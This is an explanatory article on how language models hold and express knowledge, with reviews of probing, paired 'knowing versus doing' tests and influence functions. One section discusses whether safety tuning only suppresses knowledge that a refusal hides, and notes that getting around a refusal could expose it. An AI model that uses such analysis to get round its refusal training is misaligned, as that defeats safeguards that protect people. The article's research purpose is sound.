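# Knowledge and behaviour in language models: facts, concepts, skills and the effect of safety tuning

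## Facts, concepts, skills and the stages of training

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its developers run an enormous body of writing through a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts well what comes next. Besides grammar, the network learns capitals and dates, how a combustion engine works, and the steps for solving an equation. Researchers call this the model's knowledge, meaning whatever in the trained network makes correct answers and competent work possible.

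What a model knows can differ from what its output shows. A model can recite a method and then get the calculation wrong, or answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. It can also refuse to answer because its developer trained it to, for example when asked for help building a weapon. This case matters most in practice, because a refusal looks the same from outside whether the information is still in the network or gone. If it is still there, anyone who gets around the refusal may get it. *Expressed knowledge* is what a model's output shows when the model is asked in a given way. *Unexpressed knowledge* is what the ordinary output does not show but researchers can recover by other means.

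Anyone searching a language model for unexpressed knowledge must first decide what kind of knowledge to look for, because a test that detects a stored date may not show whether the model knows a technique.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The usual vocabulary comes from education. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, of the University of Chicago, began meeting with measurement specialists so that universities could share exam questions that tested the same thing. They published a classification of learning goals in 1956, and a group led by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl revised it in 2001. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) explains that the 1956 category "Knowledge" covered both a subject matter and the act of recalling it. The 2001 revision puts these on separate scales, one for kinds of knowledge and one for what the student does with it. In the goal "remember the law of supply and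 demand", the law belongs on the first scale and remembering belongs on the second.

The scale for kinds of knowledge has four entries:

- *Factual knowledge* covers the basic elements of a subject, meaning its terms and specific details.
- *Conceptual knowledge* covers the relations that tie those elements into a larger structure: categories, principles, theories and models.
- *Procedural knowledge* is knowing how to do something. It takes in algorithms and techniques, and also the criteria for deciding when to use them.
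- *Metacognitive knowledge*, which the revision added, is knowledge about thinking, including one's own.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply all four types of knowledge to AI systems in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*. They count database rows as factual knowledge, equations and causal graphs as conceptual, and libraries of reusable code as procedural. Metacognitive knowledge, the fourth type, is less relevant than the other three to whether tuning has erased an answer.

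Boiling water gives an example of each. It is a fact that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and a person can know this for a lifetime without knowing why. The concept behind it is a relation between two pressures. Water gives off vapour, and the pressure of that vapour rises with temperature. Nave, in *Saturated Vapor Pressure*, defines the boiling point as the temperature at which the vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surroundings. Air pressure is lower on a mountain, so water boils at a lower temperature there.

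Someone who has the concept can work out cases that nobody has taught them. Nave's rule of thumb is that a change of about 28 millimetres of mercury in the surrounding pressure moves water's boiling point by 1 °C. In Aspen, Colorado, at 8,000 feet, the pressure is 560 millimetres instead of the 760 at sea level, according to the University of Oxford's *The Drive To Make Things Happen*. Dividing the difference of 200 by 28 gives a drop of about 7 degrees, which puts the boiling point near 93 °C. The Oxford page gives 92 °C. An error of one degree is reasonable, since Nave's rule holds only within a few degrees of 100 °C. The same concept explains why a pressure cooker is fast, since higher pressure raises the boiling point.

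Adjusting cooking for elevation is a skill. A "3-minute" egg may need 5 minutes at 5,000 feet, where water boils at about 95 °C, and braised meat may need a quarter more time, according to Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation* (2023). Oven-roasted meat needs no change, because elevation does not affect oven temperature. A competent cook gives the egg and the braised meat more time, leaves the roast alone, and does not turn up the flame to cook the egg faster, because water in an open pan in Aspen stays at 92 °C however hard it boils.

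People often know a fact without understanding the concept behind it. In a survey of Americans described in Pew Research Center's *Does water’s boiling point change with altitude?*, only 34% said that water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than in Los Angeles. Another 39% said the temperature would be the same, and 26% said it would be higher in Denver. Some of those who answered wrongly, though, may have understood the concept of vapour pressure but not known the fact that Denver is much higher than Los Angeles. Most test questions for language models also draw on more than one kind of knowledge, so it is unclear from a wrong answer which kind the model lacked.

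### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) gave a classic argument that having a skill is more than knowing a set of truths. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player could memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he might not recall the right maxim at the right moment, or might not see how to apply it.

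Ryle concludes that knowing how to apply truths cannot itself consist of knowing more truths. If a person needed a further truth to tell him how to apply the maxims, he would have to apply that truth too, which would require another, and the series would never end. Conversely, a person can be a clever cook without ever having considered a general statement about cooking. A good teacher of cooking can also be a very bad cook.

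Ryle went on to argue that even a plain fact takes some skill to possess properly. He imagined a man who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but cannot use the list to work out how far Oxford is from a village between them. Ryle called this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". The distinction also applies to language models. A model that completes "At sea level, water boils at" with the right number has shown museum-possession of the fact, but only a question that requires using the number can test whether it also has workshop-possession.

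Not all philosophers accept the split. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view in 2001, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the dispute. They argue that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim. An obvious objection is that a person could learn this from an instructor pointing at a swimmer and still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that the swimmer must grasp the truth in a "practical" manner. Critics find that notion obscure or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

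Evidence from psychology has not settled the matter either. After brain surgery, the patient HM could form no new memories of facts, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This suggests that a skill can improve without factual knowledge. The objection is that HM could not begin a trial until he was told again what the task was, so his performance still involved some factual knowledge.

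Both camps accept that a person can state how to do something and still be unable to do it. That is enough to justify testing the two abilities separately in language models, whichever camp is right.

### Where the borders blur

A written procedure is also a set of facts. Colorado State University Extension's rule for canning fruit in boiling water is to add 1 minute per 1,000 feet of elevation if the sea-level time is 20 minutes or less, and 2 minutes per 1,000 feet if it is longer. A model could store that rule the same way it stores the capital of France. Applying it to a 25-minute recipe at 6,000 feet (12 extra minutes, 37 in total) is a small skill, and understanding why the rule is needed requires the concept behind it.

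Ryle would have objected to calling a recipe a fact, since recipes are instructions, and one cannot affirm or deny an instruction. But it is easy to rewrite an instruction as a statement about what happens if someone follows it. Ryle considered this and replied that a person might accept any number of such statements and still be unable to cook.

The taxonomy's second scale addresses this problem. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* gives recalling how to perform CPR as an example of remembering and carrying out pH tests on water as an example of applying, though both involve procedural knowledge. It also warns that drawing the kinds of knowledge as separate steps can mislead. For studies of language models, the simplest approach is to classify a test by what it requires. A test measures factual knowledge about a procedure if the model only has to state the steps, and skill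 if the model has to carry them out on a case it has not seen.

The difference between explaining a procedure and performing it is harder to see in a language model than in a cook. A recipe for an omelette is plainly different from an omelette, but a model's explanation of long division and its performance of long division are both text. A worked example that the model reproduces from memory can be mistaken for a calculation.

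Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, had difficulty separating declarative from procedural knowledge experimentally. They had GPT-4 split worked solutions into "declarative" hints, the independent facts that a question requires, and "procedural" hints, a general plan with no specifics. Then they gave 32 models one or both kinds of hint on 13 sets of questions and recorded how much the error rate fell. The facts were listed in the order in which a solver would use them, which revealed part of the plan, so they mixed in irrelevant statements and shuffled the list. With that correction, plans helped more than facts on only three of the 13 sets, two of them elementary arithmetic.

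The study tested models from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. It also measured what a model can do with knowledge it is given, not what it already knows. The leak through the ordering has more lasting relevance, because any test that tries to isolate facts can also reveal a method through the order in which it presents them.

### From base model to assistant

A model acquires its knowledge and its way of responding to users at different stages of training. *Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. It may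 follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in its training text.

Everything after pretraining is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect example conversations, written by people or by other models, and train the base model to predict the replies. The method is the same as in pretraining, but it uses much less text. The resulting model answers questions in the style of the examples.

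In *preference training*, the model produces two or more replies to a request, a person or another model marks which is better, and training makes replies of the preferred sort more likely. Some methods first train a separate scoring model on the comparisons and then use its scores to train the language model, while others train on the comparisons directly. Developers now also do a lot of training on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

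*Refusal training* is the main part of *safety tuning*. It usually happens within the other two stages rather than as a separate one. The example conversations include harmful requests followed by a polite refusal, and the comparisons favour refusing such requests over complying with them. Developers usually add harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful replies, so that the model does not learn to refuse every question containing the word "kill".

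All of these stages change the same weights, so a change in the weights does not by itself show what has happened to a given fact. Some researchers hold that post-training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. On that view, refusal training changes what the model says and little else. The view needs testing, because it does not follow from the training procedure.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

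One way to test it is to examine the model's internals. Gao and colleagues call knowledge *implicit* when it exists only in a model's weights or internal activity and can't be read directly like a database entry. They also list ways researchers have studied such knowledge. Some use cloze queries, which give the model a sentence with a blank to fill. Others trace a piece of knowledge to specific computations in the network, or decode it with a simple linear formula.

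The internal methods depend on how the network processes text. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. A large model has dozens of layers. Each layer adds to a token's list using the lists for that token and earlier ones, so the list for "bank" comes to reflect whether the earlier text was about a river or a loan. A token's list at a given layer is its *hidden state*. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new hidden states for every text. Knowledge is stored in the weights and affects the hidden states when the text is relevant to it.

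A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers often find that some property varies along a line in that space, which they call a *direction*. A common way to find a direction for truth is to feed the model several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract the false average from the true one. If the difference tracks truth, new true statements will tend to fall further along it than new false ones. The same method applied to harmful and harmless requests yields a candidate direction for refusal.

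A *probe* is a small predictor that does this job systematically. In its simplest form it takes a hidden state *h*, multiplies each number by a coefficient of its own, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training sets the coefficients *w*, which define a direction, and the constant *b* so that p is high for true statements, for example, and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used to train it. If the probe classifies "water boils below 100 °C in Denver" as true but the model's written answer contradicts this, that is some evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express.

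Evidence from a probe can mislead in two ways. First, a probe with enough coefficients may learn the task from its own training examples, so its success reflects what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. Researchers can roughly estimate this effect by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. Second, information can be present in a hidden state without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the hidden state along the direction the probe identified and see whether the output changes.

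### Three explanations of a missing answer

Suppose a base model answers questions about high-altitude cooking but no longer does after safety tuning. *Suppression* means the knowledge is still in the model but tuning blocks its expression. *Overwriting* means tuning has changed or destroyed the stored knowledge. If the base model could not answer in the first place, the explanation may be *absence*, meaning the model never acquired the knowledge.

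The explanations predict different results for probes, relearning tests and indirect questions. A *relearning test* measures how fast the lost knowledge returns when the model is briefly retrained. An indirect question requires the knowledge without mentioning it directly, such as a problem about an undercooked egg in Aspen instead of a question about a boiling point.

| Explanation | Probe | Relearning test | Indirect questions |
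|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Reads the answer about as well as in the base model | Knowledge returns quickly, and retraining on some items brings back others | Often answered correctly |
| Overwriting | Does much worse than in the base model | About as slow as learning new material, and only the retrained items return | Wrong, or in line with whatever replaced the old knowledge |
| Absence | No better than chance, in the base model too | As slow as learning new material | Wrong, before tuning as well as after |

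After tuning, knowledge that has been overwritten looks almost the same as knowledge the model never had. Examining the base model shows which it is, so researchers who study only the tuned assistant can seldom tell the difference.

None of these predictions is strict. A probe can miss knowledge that the network stores in a form too complicated for a simple formula. Indirect questions and relearning can make a lost fact seem to be still stored, because the model may rebuild it from a concept. If a model loses the fact that water boils at 92 °C in Aspen but keeps the relation between pressure and boiling, it may still work out that eggs take longer to cook there. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, are better for testing because the model can't derive them from a principle. Rebuilding is harder to rule out for skills, because almost any skill is made of smaller ones that the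 model uses elsewhere.

An ordinary test score cannot replace these methods. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and counts a refusal as a failure. A model's score is then the chance that it answers multiplied by its accuracy when it does.

| Invented case | Chance of answering | Accuracy when answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| After suppression | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
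| After overwriting | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The base model answers 960 questions and gets 768 right. Under suppression, the tuned model answers only 300 but is as reliable on those as before, so it gets 240 right. Under overwriting, it answers 960 by guessing among four options, which also yields 240. A reader can't tell suppression from overwriting by the fall in score from 0.77 to 0.24 alone. A model that had never learned the material but guessed on as many questions would also score 0.24.

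Reporting the two factors separately is an obvious improvement and takes no extra effort, but it can still lead to wrong conclusions. The 300 questions that the suppressed model answers may be ones that are easy for it or that it classifies as harmless. Its accuracy of 0.80 on them could not then be used to estimate its accuracy on the 700 it refuses, and tuning could have destroyed the knowledge needed for those without changing either factor. Suppression can also occur without refusal. A model that has learned to give wrong answers on a topic, while the right ones remain in the network, can produce exactly the figures in the overwriting row.

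## Tests that compare what a model can state with what it can do

Researchers can learn more from test scores by testing the same knowledge in two ways. In a *paired test*, a model first states something, such as the definition of a concept or the rule for playing a game well, and then gets a task that requires using it. If the statement is right but the model fails the task, the researcher knows that the model could at least state what it failed to apply. Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim but still played badly, would fail this kind of test.

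### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that models define correctly and then misuse. In its opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a verse with a word that does not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly says that the word does not rhyme.

Their argument starts from exams, which cover a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask. People trust exams anyway because humans misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept.

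Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each text 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if f\* is the only member of F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S, and no smaller subset of S is enough. A model has *potemkin understanding* (named after the sham villages of legend) if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone but differs elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, and may mislead if they don't.

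For the experiment, the researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Three tasks then tested whether a model could use the concepts it had defined correctly:

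- *Classify*: decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept. For the biases, the examples were Reddit posts whose authors asked whether they were overreacting.
- *Generate*: produce an instance under extra constraints, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- *Edit*: complete or change an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one.

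| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Classification has the highest published rate but the smallest share of wrong answers. Because a model guessing on this yes-or-no task would be wrong half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of errors so that guessing would score 1. If a model knows some answers and guesses the others, the doubled figure estimates how often it guesses. For example, a model that guesses on 55% of the questions and misses half of those gets 27.5% wrong. The estimate doesn't hold if the errors are systematic. Generation and editing need no such correction because random words would almost never form a correct answer, such as a sonnet.

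### From wrong answers to a lack of understanding

The results are good evidence that a correct definition is a poor predictor of how a model will use a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that the rates "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". That conclusion depends on a comparison with people, but no group of people took the tasks. The paper gives selected examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but these don't show how common such errors are.

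The researchers concede that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have applied it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which the keystone also included several correct classifications, and found that this made success on ten further questions only modestly more likely. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

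The formal definition is stricter still, because an interpretation that differs from f\* on even one text counts as potemkin understanding. It doesn't allow for slips, although a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line still understands what a haiku is.

Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. One game-theory prompt asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse) and no repeated numbers. A model may understand Pareto optimality but fail at the search or arithmetic needed to build the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task they were scored on, but only 18% and 27% of the generation tasks on psychological biases. The game-theory result is also based on at most nine responses per model.

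Classification has a different problem, because the correct answer is sometimes a matter of judgement. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on only 9% of the game-theory examples, where the answer can be calculated. It was wrong on 41% of the Reddit posts, where the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether a post showed, for example, naive cynicism.

The researchers also tested whether the models' errors reflected a consistent misunderstanding of each concept or inconsistent use of it. They had nine models write true and false instances of each concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether each of their own examples was a true instance. The models were inconsistent in 11% of cases on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and OpenAI's o3-mini under 2%. DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent in only 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks, so inconsistency cannot be the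 main explanation for its errors.

A second automated test gave much worse results. After answering a question from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, a model had to write five related questions, answer them, and rewrite each answer with a subtle error. It then graded both versions. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, and in about 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where the model's original answer is wrong and the model marks it correct. But the bound holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model may instead miss a small planted error because it didn't check thoroughly, or it may fail to plant a real error and then seem to grade wrongly when it marks the answer correct.

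A definition can be a single stored fact about a concept. Classifying new examples comes closer to testing conceptual knowledge, and generating examples under constraints also tests skill. The evidence against conceptual knowledge is therefore the 27.5% classification result, which is better than guessing but far below the 94.2% for definitions. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figure does not describe current models.

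### Working out the right move and making another

For skills, the paired test compares how well a model can state a method with how well it can carry it out. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used *bandit* games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In their version, the options are coloured buttons and the player has 50 presses. Each press gives a random reward around an average that differs from button to button. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far earns rewards now, but trying others may reveal a better one.

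The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, balances the two. It gives each button a score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In the simple version that the researchers used for their worked examples, the score after n presses is

score = average payoff + √(1/n)

A button that nobody has pressed has an unlimited bonus, so the rule tries every button once before comparing scores. One of the researchers' examples looks like this after three presses:

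| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | unlimited | unlimited |
| Orange | 0 | none yet | unlimited | unlimited |

The rule selects yellow next, although green's payoff so far has been high. Seven presses later, green's average has dropped to 0.54 over four presses, which gives it a score of 1.04. Red has averaged 1.13 over three presses and has a score of 1.71, so the rule now selects red. Green's first payoff was lucky, and a player who had settled on green would not have discovered that red's average was higher.

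The bonus can also favour a button with a lower average. A button that has averaged 0.6 over 16 presses scores 0.85, while one that has averaged 0.5 over 4 presses scores 1.0. The rule picks the second button because its average is less certain.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were off, because the model had trouble with logarithms and square roots. By that standard, 87% of its reasoning was correct. When its reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases it made a *greedy* choice, meaning it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when another button was right. The paper also gives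 89% for correct reasoning in an appendix and 64% for greedy choices in the introduction, but the gap between reasoning and action is large with any of these figures.

The 58% measures one specific failure, which is not trying new buttons. Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best overall, and pressing it counts as correct. All the greedy choices therefore came while at least one button was untried. The calculation is also easy to get right at that stage, because any untried button has an unlimited score.

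The paper reproduces one response in full. The model had pressed green seven times and blue four times. It miscalculated the scores for both and wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores. It then concluded that green had the highest score and pressed green. The press matched the conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted the scores the model had just written. This single response can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that what Schmied and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap" can arise within the written reasoning.

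They then trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The models reasoned in writing as they played bandit games, and training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Both models lost less to poor choices afterwards. With ten buttons, the share that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Giving the model an extra point for each new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training also improved play at noughts and crosses, where the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 (1 is a win and −1 a loss).

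The researchers describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the other models, so the evidence that it narrowed is indirect. The trained models' better play shows that they explore more, but it is little evidence of whether they could already calculate the right move.

### Three kinds of knowledge in one field

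*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies the knowledge a security specialist needs as factual, conceptual or procedural. Its 345 knowledge points come from three online guides to becoming a specialist. Two practitioners labelled each point, and a more experienced colleague settled disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo wrote multiple-choice questions from reference material on each point, and human experts checked them, which left 11,050 questions. A model's answer counted as correct only if it chose the right option in five repeated runs and with that option in each of the four positions.

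On 276 of the 345 points, at least one of the 12 models they tested scored 90% or more. Of those 276 points, 230 were factual or conceptual, which is 83%. That seems to show that models are much weaker on procedures, but the figure means little without the make-up of the test. Factual and conceptual points made up 257 of the 345, or 74%. If the kind of knowledge made no difference, about 206 of the 276 would have been factual or conceptual anyway. The success rate within each kind, which follows from the published counts, is more informative:

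| Kind of knowledge | Points in the test | Points on which some model reached 90% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 106 | 88% |
| Conceptual | 136 | 124 | 91% |
| Procedural | 88 | 46 | 52% |

The difference is real and larger than a comparison of 83% with 74% suggests, but part of it comes from the number of questions. A factual point had between five and six questions on average, and a procedural point had about 91. A model that is right 85% of the time on both will get five out of five about 44% of the time by luck, but it will reach 90% on 91 questions only about 11% of the time. Taking the best of 12 models increases this advantage for factual points. Accuracy over all the questions of each kind avoids the problem, and a gap remains. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 95% on factual questions, 95% on conceptual ones and 82% on procedural ones.

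Whether the gap concerns skill is less clear. Every question was multiple-choice, so no model had to run a tool or repair a system. Choosing the right command from four options is closer to knowing facts about a procedure than to carrying it out. The procedural points on which models did well included common commands such as ping and grep, while the worst results were mostly on specialised tools such as Metasploit and Aircrack-ng, which Wang and colleagues suggest appear less often in training text. If so, the scores may depend more on how rare the material is than on what kind of knowledge it requires.

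DeepSeek's results fit that reading. DeepSeek-R1, which was built from DeepSeek-V3 and trained to reason at length, scored 76% on the procedural questions, compared with 81% for V3. Longer reasoning helps little with a command that the model doesn't remember. The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, though, because V3's score is the best of three prompting methods and R1 was tested with only one.

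Unlike the other paired tests, the study has factual and procedural points that cover different topics, so a low procedural score does not mean that a model knew the facts about a tool and failed to use it.

### Recognising a belief and predicting what follows

Two studies from October 2026 keep the situation the same and change only the model's task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests models' *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe or intend and how that affects what they do. One of its four benchmarks, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some information. A shopper might pick up a sealed packet without knowing that the food inside has spoiled. The model then answers three questions, each with two possible answers: whether she is aware of the problem, what she will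 do next, and whether her behaviour was reasonable.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but it correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged that behaviour 26.2% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing and doesn't show the difference between these results.

Guessing would get half the predictions right, so 28.9% is a sign of systematic error. One pattern Saxena and colleagues found in the failures was that predictions followed what was true in the world instead of what the character could know. A model that made this error would expect the shopper to put the packet back. But a score below chance could also come from a preference for one type of answer, if that type is usually wrong in the test. The same kind of preference could raise the recognition score.

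The gap also varied between benchmarks. On SimpleToM, all three models in the study did worse on application than on recognition, by 21 to 72 percentage points. On OpenToM, the difference ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, Qwen 2.5 7B did better at reasoning about changes in mental states than at identifying the states. The models had 7 to 20 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models, and every question was multiple-choice.

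Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied actions instead of predictions. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Because the researchers knew the layout, they could tell which moves were best and whether the model was right about its position. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

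Those three cases compare stated beliefs directly with actions. To measure the gap over 3,194 moves, the researchers instead used probes to decode beliefs from the model's hidden states. They also inferred from the model's choices how much it seemed to value each state of the game. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

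Suppose a probe gives a 70% chance that the model believes it is in cell A and a 30% chance that it believes it is in cell B. Moving up leads to a position worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving left leads to one worth 1 from either. Moving up has an expected value of 1.4 and moving left 1.0, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.4. The gap excludes losses due to uncertainty about position. A model that knew its position could expect 1.7 (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1), but the 0.3 difference between 1.7 and 1.4 is not included in the gap.

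The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. After reasoning, its actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, although the probes located the model less precisely. The calculation depends on the inferred values, which are a rough guide. They predicted the model's moves in new situations 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues accept that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

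Their work also suggests that when a model states a choice, it may be reporting a decision it has already reached. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The preferred move typically became fixed about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the model announced a choice in its reasoning, the forced choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The reasoning text still has an effect, since inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the forced choice to match it.

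### Knowledge, retrieval or execution

A model can fail the second half of a paired test for at least three reasons, and the wrong answer can be the same in each case. Suppose a model states that water boils at 92 °C in Aspen but then gives the sea-level time for boiling an egg there. It may lack the concept that connects temperature with cooking time. It may have the concept but not retrieve it when the question is about eggs. Or it may retrieve the concept but make a mistake in working out the time.

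Researchers can narrow down why a model fails to use what it can state by giving it part of what it needs. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of the character's state of mind, Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model could already identify that state of mind almost perfectly, so the reminder added little new information. This suggests a failure of retrieval, but much remains unexplained, since guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%.

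On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over time, the same kind of help was not enough. Given a table of the correct mental states, the three models scored 42%, 22% and 14.5% overall on questions with seven or eight options, the last of which is about what guessing would give. Here the models seem to have had trouble working with the information, unless they could not use the table's format.

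Schmied and colleagues tried something similar with the bandit games by making the model press every button once at the start. Gemma 2 27B then played almost as well as the UCB rule. The model could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, which again suggests that it explored too little on its own.

Help of this kind can also supply the missing knowledge instead of revealing it. Worked examples from closely related stories raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour to 66% but lowered its accuracy on judging that behaviour from 26% to 14%, so the examples did more than bring out a general ability. Results from further training are even harder to interpret. When Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, it matched the rule's performance, but a model with no previous grasp of exploration might have learned to explore from that many games. Saxena and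 colleagues likewise note that recovery in their own results does not establish that the model already had the required knowledge.

None of these comparisons can show whether post-training caused the gap. Schmied et al. and Saxena et al. tested post-trained models but did not run the same pairs on the base models. Llama's failure to apply what it recognises could come from pretraining or post-training.

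Paired tests also start from something the model states correctly, so they miss knowledge it leaves unstated. The model may refuse to answer, or its report may omit a danger that its hidden states encode, as happens with some clinical hazards. Even a correct statement may be recited from memory, since definitions of a haiku and explanations of the UCB rule appear in many books and web pages. To find out how far an answer depends on particular passages, researchers have to examine the model's training text.

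## Tracing answers back to the training text

If a model gives the right height for Mount Everest, the figure almost certainly appeared in its training text. When a model works out the slope of a line, it may be repeating a calculation from that text, or it may have learned the method from other examples and applied it to new numbers. To find out which, researchers look for the training documents that made the answer more likely.

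The direct way to test whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less probable. That takes a full training run for every document. *Influence functions*, a statistical technique from the 1970s, instead estimate the effect of removing a document from the finished model's training data, without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the technique up to a model with 52 billion weights.

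### How influence functions work

The technique addresses a counterfactual question: how would the probability of this answer change if a certain document had counted for slightly more in training? Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as low as possible. The loss L(x, θ) of a document x is low when the model gives its text a high probability. Giving x a little extra weight ε changes the target of training to

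θ\*(ε) = the weights that minimise (average loss over all documents + ε · L(x, θ))

With ε at 0, these are the weights of the actual model, θ\*. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. The influence of x is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from 0:

influence = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ\*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(x, θ\*) is the document's *gradient*. It has one entry per weight, which states how fast the document's loss would rise if that weight increased. Training lowers the loss, hence the minus sign at the front.
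- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. If a change in the weights would do a lot of damage on other documents, the inverse shrinks it.
- ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Multiplying it entry by entry with the change in the weights, and adding up the products, gives the effect on the answer.

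In an invented model with a single weight, suppose the document's gradient is −2, the Hessian is 4 and the answer's gradient is 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so the document makes the answer more probable. If the other documents constrained the weight more strongly, making the Hessian 40, the influence would be only 0.15. Adding one copy of the document to a training set of N documents corresponds to ε = 1/N, so its estimated effect is the influence divided by N.

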